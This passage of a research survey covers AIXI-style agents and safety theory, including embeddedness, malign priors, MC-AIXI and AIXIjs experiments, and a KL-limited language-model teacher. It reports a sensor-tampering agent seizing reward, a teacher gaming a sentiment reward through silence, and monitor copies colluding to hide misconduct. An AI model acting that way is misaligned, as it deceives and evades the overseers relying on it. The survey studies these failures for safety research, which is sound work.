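The pessimistic agent's respect for precedent can survive in the same way if its class is finite. Suppose the class consists of 1,000 hypotheses, each paired with a variant that predicts hell after $E$ and has $2^{-20}$ times its weight. The heaviest pair always holds at least a thousandth of the total weight, so its hell variant holds at least about $9\times10^{-10}$. If $1-\beta$ is smaller than this, the agent always takes that variant into account and never causes $E$ first, whatever the world is like. In an infinite class, the weight may spread ever more thinly, and the original theorem relies on the class containing a true hypothesis to prevent this. The guarantee that the agent will eventually do as well as its mentor requires a true hypothesis even when the class is finite.

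### An agent outside its world

Besides AIXI's missing hypotheses, Demski and Garrabrant also object to its separation from its environment. They compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but never has to consider whether the game might alter their brain. They call such agents dualistic. An *embedded* agent is made of the same material as its world, is smaller than that world, and can be changed by events in it.

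Suppose a robot can take a shortcut past a strong magnet, which would corrupt its memory and make all its later choices random. The shortcut leads to a place where good choices earn 0.9 per step and random ones earn 0.2, while the usual route earns 0.6. AIXI is defined as if the same maximisation will choose every later action, so it values the shortcut at about 0.9 per step, takes it, and earns 0.2.

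AIXI can represent some kinds of damage, such as a crushed camera or motors that stop responding after a fall. But its hypotheses take actions as given and predict only percepts, so none of them can express that the magnet changes which actions the robot will choose. The ignorant agent in the discussion of self-modification likewise cannot represent how changes to its own program affect the actions it will choose.

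Giving the agent a model of itself creates another difficulty. Suppose it can take either a \$5 note or a \$10 note, and is already certain that it will take the \$5. The expected value of taking the \$10 is then an average over cases with total probability zero, so Bayes' rule gives 0/0, which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that looks for proofs about what each choice would earn. If it proves that taking the \$10 would earn nothing, it takes the \$5. The proved statement is then true, but only because the agent never takes the \$10, and in logic any "if-then" statement with a false condition is true. Löb's theorem implies that such an agent will find this proof if it searches for long enough.

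Some critics of AIXI argue that a real agent has to solve different kinds of problems from the ones AIXI solves with unlimited computation. They are not objecting that nobody can run AIXI.

### When actions count as evidence

The obvious repair is to let AIXI predict its own actions with the same universal prior it uses for percepts. Researchers had mostly assumed that this would fail. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) define such an agent, joint AIXI, and prove part of this assumption.

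A problem arises when the agent's hypotheses cover actions and percepts together, because its actions then affect the weights of its hypotheses about the world. An example is an agent with two such hypotheses in an environment where each percept copies the last action.

| Hypothesis | Probability of each action taken | Probability that the percept copies it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: actions are coin tosses, percepts copy them | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
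| D: actions follow a certain pattern, percepts copy them 60 per cent of the time | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the agent's actions happen to follow D's pattern, each step multiplies the odds on D by 1.2. Even if C starts with 99 per cent of the weight, D overtakes it after 26 steps, and the agent comes to believe that copying often fails, though it has never seen copying fail. Ordinary AIXI would compare only the probabilities of the percepts, and would strongly favour C.

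A universal prior also contains a hypothesis that combines D's pattern with perfect copying, and this hypothesis would outweigh the others in this example. An action sequence that makes the universal prior fail must therefore be incomputable. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some such sequence, the probability of the whole run of copied percepts tends to zero under joint AIXI's model but stays above a positive constant under AIXI's usual mixture.

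Wyeth and Hutter point out that their negative result is limited, because an adversary chooses the actions in the proof and joint AIXI's own policy may never produce such a sequence. They also prove that rescaling the model's probabilities to sum to one lets it learn every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are. It is not known whether anything similar holds for environments with randomness. Neither result is a safety guarantee, but the positive one removes one reason to think the direct repair is hopeless.

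*The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* makes the more practical argument that the embeddedness objection may matter less while AI develops gradually, because self-improvement currently looks more like faster software engineering than like an agent rewriting its own mind. This argument concerns how urgent the problem is and doesn't show that AIXI models the magnet correctly.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

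*Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, introduces a way for equally powerful agents to predict one another. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult. Given a program $T$, an input and a number $p$, a reflective oracle answers whether $T$ outputs 1 with a probability above $p$. $T$ may consult the same oracle, including about itself.

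This could lead to a paradox, because a program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output the less likely one. The oracle avoids the contradiction by giving each answer with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 half the time, so neither answer is wrong. In general, the oracle must answer correctly when the true probability is above or below $p$, but when the two are equal it may give either answer or choose at random. It has similar freedom when a program might never produce an output.

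Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to build a class of policies that contains every computable policy and the Bayes-optimal policies for agents whose hypotheses cover that class. These agents can therefore give positive weight to one another's true behaviour. The oracle is limit computable, so a program can approximate the agents. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

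This restores realisability, and with it on-policy convergence, in a world that contains other such agents. That matters because most of the safety theorems assume realisability. But a theorem about a pessimistic agent or an imitator wouldn't carry over automatically. Someone would have to show that the new class also contains the agent's policy and every special hypothesis used in the theorem's proof.

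A Bayes-optimal agent in an unknown environment may still explore too little. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents use Thompson sampling instead, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which none can gain more than a small amount by changing its policy alone. But those agents explore traps, and an equilibrium can be bad for everyone, as when both players defect forever in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

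Wyeth and Hutter consider AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. They say its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation, which leaves unclear how such an agent would treat opportunities to improve itself.

### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues combine reflective oracles with self-prediction. Their agent's hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent, so it predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. Such a hypothesis can say that the robot's choices will become random near the magnet. If the agent then evaluates the shortcut using the actions it expects to take, it estimates its value at 0.2 and keeps to the usual route. However, it still needs some reason to believe that magnets have this effect before it encounters one.

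The agent also treats its own choice as evidence about similar agents. Suppose two copies play a single prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent believes the other will make the same choice with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $0.7p$ and defecting is worth $0.3p+(1-p)$. It therefore cooperates if $p$ is above 5/7. In standard game theory, defecting is the better choice whatever $p$ is, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

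Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents converge to approximately best responses, given their beliefs about themselves and each other, if the truth is among the agents' hypotheses. Their construction provides the required hypotheses for a class that covers all computable universes. They also show that a prior favouring short programs leads agents to expect to be similar to each other, since a universe with two similar agents is simpler to describe than one with two unrelated ones.

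This can help safety, because an agent that understands how others depend on it can avoid pointless conflict. But the theorem doesn't determine whose interests the cooperation serves. If people assigned one copy of an agent to monitor another, the same reasoning could lead each copy to expect the other to help hide its misconduct.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and a collaborator introduced in 2020, drops the requirement that a hypothesis predict everything. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, and is correct if the set contains the true distribution. The agent judges a policy by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. For the machine above, a hypothesis could put the failure rate anywhere between 2 and 8 per cent, changing from one use to the next. This hypothesis would be correct without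 explaining why the machine fails. The pessimistic agent also assumes the worst case, but each of its hypotheses gives a definite probability to every future percept.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) applies this to slot machines. Suppose the agent knows that arm A pays 0.5 on average, while arm B's average may vary between 0.3 and 0.9. It chooses A, because A guarantees more. If B always pays 0.9, the agent gets 0.4 less per step than it could have, but this loss isn't regret, because the theory measures regret against the reward that an agent could guarantee if it knew which credal set was correct. If the agent's class also contains a correct hypothesis with a narrower range for B, that benchmark can rise, and the agent then has to learn to meet it.

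The paper proves upper bounds on this regret, which in some cases grow like the square root of the number of steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. It leaves open when an efficient algorithm exists and how to extend the results to reinforcement learning. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) considers a wider range of decision problems, including hypotheses that recommend one action and predict nothing about the others. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the approach to reinforcement learning.

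Of the three approaches, this one deals most directly with a world too complicated for the agent to model. It restores a guarantee about worst-case reward under a weaker realisability assumption. It doesn't give the agent a way to tell which of two unmarked doors is a trap, or stop it from holding a card up to the camera. Under a hypothesis that specifies only that reward is whatever the camera records, the card yields a reward of 1 at every step, however uncertain the rest of the world is.

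### Predictors with goals of their own

A prior can also mislead an agent whose hypotheses include the truth. Christiano argued in 2016 that the universal prior gives substantial weight to programs simulating other universes that contain beings who predict well and then manipulate the agent. People call a prior with this flaw *malign*. Wei Dai's prize-winning objection to BoMAI was a version of this argument.

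Mark Xu's restatement, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), estimates how short such a program could be. A rule like the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction for reading out one cell might take 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Xu's more cautious range is 10 to 1,000 bytes. The program doesn't have to include instructions for manipulation, because the beings would think of it themselves.

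The competing benign hypothesis is a program that simulates our universe and then locates the agent's camera in it. Here is how the two might compare, using invented numbers.

| What the program must specify | Our universe, directly | A universe of manipulators |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 300 bits | 128 bits |
| Where to read the data | 250 bits | 50 bits |
| Which data the beings choose to imitate | | 150 bits |
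| Total | 550 bits | 328 bits |

The manipulators would start with $2^{222}$ times as much weight, and good predictions would preserve that advantage. They save bits partly because they have fewer locations to choose from. The direct program has to single out one camera among all the places in the universe, most of them inside stars or dust clouds, while the manipulators consider only data that somebody uses for an important decision. Nobody knows the real numbers, though, and if the manipulators' choice of data took 400 bits instead of 150, the direct program would have a 28-bit advantage.

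Cohen's main objection, in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, is that the beings can't see which parts of their universe the program reads out. For example, the instructions of a simple machine with ten internal states include 80 places where it might write a 0, a 1 or nothing. That gives $3^{80}$ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and nothing the beings observe can reduce it. Christiano answers that they can ignore every rule whose output nobody could control and send their message through many channels at once. Reading the data from one camera on Earth would also need an elaborate rule, and the beings only have to do better than that.

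Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument because a correct reasoner who might be in a simulation *should* take the possibility seriously. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth partly concedes. The universal prior doesn't assume that a physical machine is doing the predicting, so under that prior it is surprising that the data come from such a machine, and the manipulators would explain why they do. Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice, because the manipulators' universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly quickly and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care about influencing other universes. The manipulator hypothesis would also lose weight each time an expected intervention failed to happen.

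The obstacles make the argument uncertain but don't refute it, and neither do the prediction bounds. Suppose the accurate program is 1,000 bits long and the manipulators' program holds 99 per cent of the weight whenever it makes a false prediction. Each false prediction then adds about 6.6 bits to the mixture's loss, so the bound allows around 150 of them, at moments the manipulators choose.

### Whether limited computation helps

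A limit on computing time would exclude programs that simulate a universe until it produces life, but it would also exclude the program that simulates our own universe from its laws, because both take far too long to run. That leaves programs that predict using shortcuts, and the comments on Wyeth's post disagree about which of these would get the most weight. One commenter argues that induction over short, fast programs keeps the usual error bound and behaves sensibly. Another replies that the program with the most weight might itself be an efficient learner with goals, which could predict accurately for years and still choose when to fail.

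*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether the beings could understand the prior well enough to control it with less computation than it takes to use it, which they would need to do to predict what someone using it will do. A reply in the same discussion accepts that a malign program must be more efficient than the search that finds it, but points out that algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. A universal predictor's search is wasteful enough to leave plenty of room for a more efficient malign program, but there would be little room if the predictor were already close to the most efficient possible.

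Kosoy thinks the danger doesn't depend on unlimited computation. In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy says it requires an agent that prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations, and is intelligent enough to reason about which universes might contain simulators. The agent needn't simulate those universes in detail, since rough statistics about them could be enough. On this view, a weak agent is safe only because it can't yet reason this way, and it loses that protection as it improves. David Matolcsi (2024) likewise argues, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, that the universal prior isn't essential to the worry.

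The original argument relies on simulating whole universes, so limited computation weakens it, but limited computation also removes the exact hypotheses that would compete with a scheming predictor. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen accepted a related point, that replacing BoMAI's exact planning with an approximation might give unwanted optimisers inside the system a new way to interfere.

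Pessimism lets a malign hypothesis with very little weight steer the agent towards familiar actions, but not unprecedented ones. With $1-\beta=5\times10^{-9}$, a hypothesis with a weight of one in 100 million can do this by predicting zero reward forever unless the agent takes some familiar action. AIXI would practically ignore that prediction, but the pessimistic agent takes the action, even if it earns 0.3 and the agent's routine earns 0.6. If the required action is unprecedented, the agent also considers the possibility that a new event leads to zero reward forever. Every option then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent calls its mentor. The mentor may also take over while the agent is taking a familiar required action, since the agent expects its mentor to earn more. If the mentor does something else and reward doesn't fall to zero, the malign hypothesis is refuted.

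## Experiments with computable agents and language models

AIXI had no practical implementation for its first ten years. In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), Veness, Ng and colleagues presented what they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation. The fullest account is *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), which appeared in a journal in 2011.

### A version of AIXI that plays small games

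The program replaces both of AIXI's impossible calculations with feasible ones. For prediction, it uses suffix trees instead of the class of all computable environments. These trees predict each bit of the next percept from the most recent bits of the history. For example, a small tree might give the next bit a 0.9 probability of being 1 if the last bit was 1, and otherwise base its prediction on the bit before that as well. There are 458,330 trees with a depth of at most five, and the number roughly squares with each extra level. But an algorithm called context tree weighting computes the exact Bayes mixture over all of them in time proportional to the depth. As in AIXI, simpler models start with more weight.

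For planning, the program simulates a few hundred possible futures of up to $m$ steps and averages the results. At each point $h$ in a simulation, it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}} .$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average total reward from earlier simulations after taking $a$, and $T$ is the number of simulations that have passed through a point. The first term favours actions that have done well, the second favours actions that have rarely been tried, and $C$ sets the balance between them. As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge to the value of the best $m$-step plan under the model.

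The agent came close to optimal play on eight small tasks without being given their rules. It matched or beat two other learning programs on every task.

| Task | Steps of experience | Simulations per decision | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 seconds |
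| Poker with three cards | 5 million | 250 | 0.1 seconds |

In Tiger, one door hides a pot of gold with a reward of 10 and the other hides a tiger with a reward of −100. Listening has a reward of −1 and gives the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. After one report, opening the door reported to be safe has an expected reward of −6.5. After two matching reports, the expected reward rises to about 6.7, so the agent has to learn to accept the penalty for listening before it opens a door.

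The largest test was a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ states, in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors.

AIXI explores when it expects the information to increase its later reward. Planning far enough ahead to see this required too much computation, so the program took random actions instead, very often at first and then less and less. In tic-tac-toe, nearly four fifths of the first 500,000 moves were random. Random exploration is harmless in games where the agent can recover from every mistake, and the argument that the agent approaches optimal reward relies on such an environment. The experiments show that a Bayes mixture and a planner can work together on an ordinary computer, but they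 don't test how such an agent behaves near a trap.

The restricted class also affects the safety proofs. Each step of Pacman adds 26 bits to the history, and the trees use at most the last 96 bits, which is less than four steps. The proof that a pessimistic agent respects precedent relies on hypotheses in which one event has permanent consequences. A suffix tree can represent those consequences only if later percepts keep showing that the event took place. It also can't distinguish the first occurrence of an event from the thousandth if the recent bits are the same. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* adds a more practical limitation: the agent could not realistically cope with real images or sound.

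### The universal agents in a maze

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter ran experiments on AIXI and its variants in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017). They knew of no other substantial experiments on AIXI, and of none at all on its variants. Their standard test was a maze of 10 by 10 tiles with one hidden reward dispenser. The agent receives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 when it stands on the dispenser, −1 when it walks over any other tile, and −10 when it hits a wall. It sees only which adjacent tiles are walls. It chose each action using 600 simulations of up to six steps, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

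The agents used one of two models. In the simpler one, the agent knows the layout and has to learn only where the dispenser is, which gives 100 hypotheses. The second model keeps separate beliefs about each tile, because listing every possible layout would have been infeasible. Even a 6 by 6 grid of walls and empty tiles has about 70 billion layouts.

The Bayes-optimal agent practically stopped exploring after about 150 steps under either model, as one would expect from the theory. In a larger maze it settled for a poor dispenser and never found a better one. It explored more under the second model, where finding one dispenser doesn't rule out others. Aslanides and colleagues report that the agent earned more reward under the second model, but Aslanides's thesis *AIXIjs*, which describes the same experiments, reports that it earned more under the first.

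Thompson sampling did worse than the Bayes-optimal agent, although it is asymptotically optimal and the Bayes-optimal agent is not. In 50 runs, it never found the dispenser before step 50. It picks one possible location, walks there and waits for a whole planning period, even though four steps without a reward are enough to be 99 per cent sure that the dispenser is not there. If the location is too far away for the planner to reach, the agent does nothing useful. These results don't contradict the optimality theorem, which is about the limit, but they show that it was a poor guide to performance over 200 steps.

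*AIXIjs* also demonstrates a dogmatic prior, using software that runs in a web browser. The agent starts in the corner of a maze that has no traps, but it believes that the adjacent tiles are probably traps, where it would receive a penalty of 5 per step forever. It is penalised only 1 per step for waiting, so it stays in the corner for the entire run.

In another demonstration, one tile rewrites the agent's sensors so that every later reward reads about $10^{16}$. The agent searched for the dispenser normally until this tile came within six steps, the limit of its planning. Then it went straight to the tile and ignored everything else. It had never stepped on the tile before, so its model must already have included what the tile does. The demonstration therefore confirms how a reward maximiser acts once it believes that it can tamper with its reward. It doesn't test whether an agent would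 arrive at that belief by itself, which is the disputed part of the camera argument.

The same run shows why good behaviour in a weak agent can be misleading. When the tile was seven steps away, an observer could not have distinguished this agent from one that had no interest in tampering. The agent's goal did not change when it took another step, but the opportunity to tamper was now within range of its planner.

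*AIXIjs* also tests agents that ignore reward and look for new observations. If a tile that produces pure noise is next to them, agents that value unpredictability stop exploring and watch it. An agent that values information, meaning a change in its beliefs, ignores the noise. Under the second model, it visited about 99 per cent of the reachable tiles in 200 steps. Both results match the theory.

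A third result is still unexplained. In the standard maze the dispenser is the only unpredictable thing, so the agents that value unpredictability end up standing on it. They earned much more reward than the Bayes-optimal agent, which is designed to maximise reward. Aslanides had expected no other agent to earn more than the Bayes-optimal one. Giving it 2,000 simulations per decision hardly helped, and a bug seemed unlikely because the agents differ by a single line of code. One possible factor is that Bayes-optimality guarantees the highest reward only on average over all the candidate mazes, whereas every run used the same maze. The planner may also have contributed. Whatever the cause, Bayes-optimality in theory was not enough to predict how the agent's approximation would rank in a maze of 100 tiles.

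### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Language models are much closer than these agents to the systems people use. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues tested whether a KL limit would keep a trained agent close to normal human behaviour. Their theorem about ideal imitators gives reason to doubt that it would. They used the base version of Mixtral, a language model that was nearly state of the art at the time and had been trained only to predict text.

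The agent plays a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral plays the student. After each student reply, a separate program rates how positive the reply sounds from 0 to 1, and the agent receives that rating as its reward. The episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). A student who sounds happy is a plausible sign of good teaching, but no one would want an agent to maximise how happy the student sounds and ignore everything else.

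The agent starts from Mixtral's predictions of what the teacher would say and learns to adjust them. Its total KL divergence from Mixtral over an episode is limited to 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 10 nats, the agent can reliably do something that Mixtral would do in one conversation out of 22,000, and with 20 nats, one out of 485 million.

Developers more often subtract a fixed penalty for each token. Cohen and colleagues tried this first but couldn't find a penalty that worked. Once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to do so also prevented the agent from learning anything. They therefore built the limit into the agent's network, which sets, before each token, how much of the remaining budget to use.

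The trained teacher mostly said nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the rating program gave the empty reply a neutral 0.5. Silence increases the total reward because empty replies are short, so more of them fit in an episode. With invented numbers, an episode might fit six friendly exchanges of 40 tokens that score 0.9 each, for a total of 5.4, or 32 silent exchanges of 8 tokens that score 0.5 each, for a total of 16. The agent with a budget of 20 nats switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. The agent with 10 nats couldn't do this within its budget and didn't always manage to keep the student silent.

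Both agents used most of their allowed divergence from Mixtral in the first few replies. After several empty replies, Mixtral gives a high probability to another, so continuing adds almost no divergence. Cohen and colleagues checked this by doubling the episode length and retraining the agents with the same total limits. This halved the average divergence allowed per token, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with a limit of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A limit that looks strict per token can therefore still allow large changes in behaviour over a long conversation.

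Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first-named teacher won.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The judge preferred the untrained base model to the two trained agents in about 85 and 89 per cent of cases, and the agent with more freedom to pursue reward was the worse teacher.

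### How much of the theorem this supports

The result fits the part of the argument in which an imitator gives some probability to simple behaviour that a real person would not show, and a reward-seeking agent finds and amplifies that behaviour. Cohen and colleagues say they did not verify another step, that policies with nearly maximal reward have short descriptions. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, whereas the simple policy in the proof searches for whatever earns the most. The experiment provides no evidence that Mixtral assigns much probability to a teacher who suddenly becomes a capable planner. A budget of 20 nats is only about 29 bits, too few to specify such a planner's program.

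The experiment also didn't include an unprecedented event or vary the amount of training data, so it didn't test the theorem's most worrying implications.

Even the supported part relies on a judgement about real teachers. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that one in 22,000 conversations collected for training would have a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". That seems right for real conversations. But a base model learns from all kinds of text, and if Mixtral's training data included many broken or half-empty transcripts, its prediction might be quite accurate. The agent would then be picking out a bad part of the data rather than exploiting the model's uncertainty about people. The practical lesson about KL limits would be the same, but the experiment would be weaker evidence for the theorem.

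The sample is small. Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. The seven runs took about 25 days on two powerful processors. The margins of error in the comparisons are at most about 5 percentage points, as one would expect from roughly 300 judged pairs per figure, but those pairs come from only three agents for each budget, one base model and one kind of conversation. One clear case is enough to show that a tight limit on total divergence can fail, but this sample is too small to estimate how often such limits fail in practice.

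### Tests of pessimism

There is less evidence about the remedies. Cohen and colleagues couldn't test the pessimistic imitator as a replacement for Mixtral, because nobody knew how to approximate it at that scale. The travel agency example tested the imitator only on a toy problem.

In their simulated slot machine, Bengio and colleagues compared their guardrails with one that had access to the true theory. With the guardrail that averages over theories, no agents exploded when the limit on estimated harm was strict. Many exploded when the limit was looser, and agents generally earned less reward than with the guardrail that had the true theory. Raising $\alpha$ makes the cautious guardrail consider fewer theories, and this at first increased reward. With a limit of 10 per cent, however, reward began to fall at high values of $\alpha$ because so many agents exploded before they could collect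 it.

Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true chance of harm, using an agent that chose arms at random for 10,000 episodes. The theorem gives a lower bound of $1-\alpha/w$ on this frequency, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true theory. If $w$ is 0.001 and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the bound is −9, which is no guarantee. At larger values of $\alpha$, the measured frequency was much higher than the bound.

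However, for actions whose true chance of causing harm was 50 per cent, the guardrail with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated the danger. Its good overall record must have come mostly from actions with a different level of risk. A test that measures only how often a guardrail overestimates danger can therefore miss failures on the actions it is meant to block.

Even a perfect test record would be limited evidence for a lifetime guarantee. If a guardrail gets through 10,000 episodes without an explosion, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence, or 300 explosions in a million episodes. The calculation also assumes that future episodes resemble the test, but a more capable agent might find actions that the tested one never considered, such as moving to the tile seven steps away.

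A failure can be more informative, depending on whether the theorem's assumptions hold. In the slot machine experiment, the true theory was certain to be among the candidates, so estimates that fell short more often than the bound allows would have meant there was a mistake in the proof or the program. Nobody can check that assumption in a language model, so a failure there might mean only that the model lacked a hypothesis the proof needs, though it would still matter to anyone relying on the model.

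Other researchers have put caution into learned systems without using any of these theorems. Ebtekar and Cohen cite *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* as evidence that developers can train pessimism into neural networks, but that method only makes the reward scores cautious. It doesn't make the model hand over control when something unprecedented is about to happen. Ebtekar and Cohen also describe a 2018 method in which a person blocks catastrophic actions until a program trained on those decisions can take over. This is closer to deferring to a mentor, but the overseer has to recognise catastrophic actions, whereas the Golden Handcuffs agent's mentor only needs to know a safe action.

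Ebtekar and Cohen give no experiments on the Golden Handcuffs agent itself. They add that researchers would still need theory to predict whether a good result would carry over to other settings. Small experiments could at least measure how often caution makes the agent ask for help, since the proven bounds may be very loose. In the travel agency, the imitator asked for help far less often than its bound allowed. If the same is true of the Golden Handcuffs agent, designers could make the imagined loss much larger without causing too many requests for help.

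## Whether trained neural networks resemble the idealised agent

The theorems about AIXI apply to neural networks only as far as the networks resemble it. AIXI has two parts, a predictor that averages over all programs and a planner that maximises reward, and a network could resemble one without the other. A model trained only to continue text may predict very well without planning, and a robot trained by trial and error may collect plenty of reward through habit. Genewein and colleagues treat universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence, but this doesn't establish how close today's networks are to it, or in which of the two respects.

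### A bias towards simple functions

A large network has enough adjustable weights to memorise its training examples and still give any answers to new ones, yet it often answers new ones well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using functions small enough to study closely. Each function gives a yes-or-no answer to every string of 7 bits. There are 128 such strings, so there are $2^{128}$ functions, about $3\times10^{38}$.

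They set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones. The probability of a function $f$ was at most roughly

$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants and $\tilde K(f)$ measures how far a standard compression method can shrink the function's list of answers. This looks a lot like Solomonoff's weights. The number of functions also doubles with each extra bit of complexity, and the two effects nearly cancel, so a random network is about as likely to be simple as complicated.

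Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing larger random weights. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but complicated functions were so numerous that the network usually computed one of them. After training on 64 of the 128 strings, this network did much worse on the other 64 than the strongly biased one, at least when the correct function was simple. Both did badly when it was very complicated. A learner that picked at random among the $2\times10^{19}$ functions that fit the training answers did no better than chance. Bayes' rule, with the random-weight probabilities as its prior, predicted fairly well how complicated the functions found by ordinary training would be.

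This is good evidence that small networks behave somewhat like Bayesian learners with a preference for simplicity. It is weaker evidence about Solomonoff's prior, because a standard compression method can't shrink the digits of π, though a short program can print them. Networks trained on two common image datasets showed the same pattern, but there were too many possible functions to check the Bayesian calculation. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the same work, left open whether the connection with Solomonoff induction is "superficial or profound".

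Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove a related result. Imagine drawing random weights again and again until the network happens to get every training example right. Suppose also that some much narrower network, the teacher, would always be right. If random weights reproduce the teacher exactly with probability $\tilde p$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the network's error rate on new examples is below $\varepsilon$, provided the number of training examples $N$ satisfies

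$$N>\frac{\ln(1/\tilde p)+3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The chance $\tilde p$ is larger than one might expect, because a wide network has many ways to imitate a narrow one. If a surplus neuron has no effect on the output, its incoming weights can take any value. Suppose the wide network has 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, the teacher has 10 hidden neurons, and each weight takes one of four values. A bound based only on the number of weights in the wide network requires about 2.9 million examples to get the error below 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. The new bound, for networks in which every neuron has its own scaling factor, requires about 84,000.

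Nobody trains networks by drawing random weights until some fit the data, and Buzaglo and colleagues leave open when ordinary training would end up at one of the rare bad solutions. A narrow network also differs from a short program, because a program can loop indefinitely.

### Bounds for full-sized language models

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, work with models that people actually use. Their bound uses Solomonoff's prior directly, with a model's compressed size standing in for its Kolmogorov complexity. Leaving out a small term, it is

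$$\text{expected loss}\ \le\ \text{training loss}+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{S\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $S$ is the compressed size in bits, $m$ the number of tokens in the training text, and $\Delta$ the range of possible losses on one token. The loss is the number of bits of surprise per token.

LLaMA2-70B has 70 billion weights. At 2 bits each, its compressed size is 140 billion bits, while the text has 1.2 trillion tokens, so the square root is about 0.2. If $\Delta$ is 18 bits, the penalty is about 3.6 bits per token, whereas guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give a loss of about 15 bits per token. The bound is therefore informative, which earlier bounds were not for models this large. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave informative bounds for models with over 800 million parameters, but only by compressing them so severely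 that they wrote ungrammatical text.

The universal prior is part of the bound here, and the proof does not require the network to use it. Any predictor with the same compressed size and training loss would get the same guarantee. The guarantee covers only cases where the model meets a context from its training text again and the next token comes out differently. Lotfi and colleagues state that it does not cover new contexts, so it does not cover unprecedented events, which are new contexts by definition.

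### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to teach networks Solomonoff induction directly in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output symbol by symbol. The Bayes mixture over the programs achieves the lowest possible loss on such data, so a network with enough capacity and perfect training would become a time-limited version of Solomonoff's predictor.

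Nobody can compute the ideal predictor, so trained networks can't be compared with it directly. Grau-Moya and colleagues could compute the exact Bayes mixture for a simpler source of data, made of the same kind of trees that the 2009 AIXI approximation used for its predictions. The largest transformers, the type of network behind language models, matched that mixture, and the largest LSTMs, an older type, nearly did. On data generated by programs, all the networks beat a loose benchmark, and larger ones did better. Transformers trained on this data also gained a little accuracy on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

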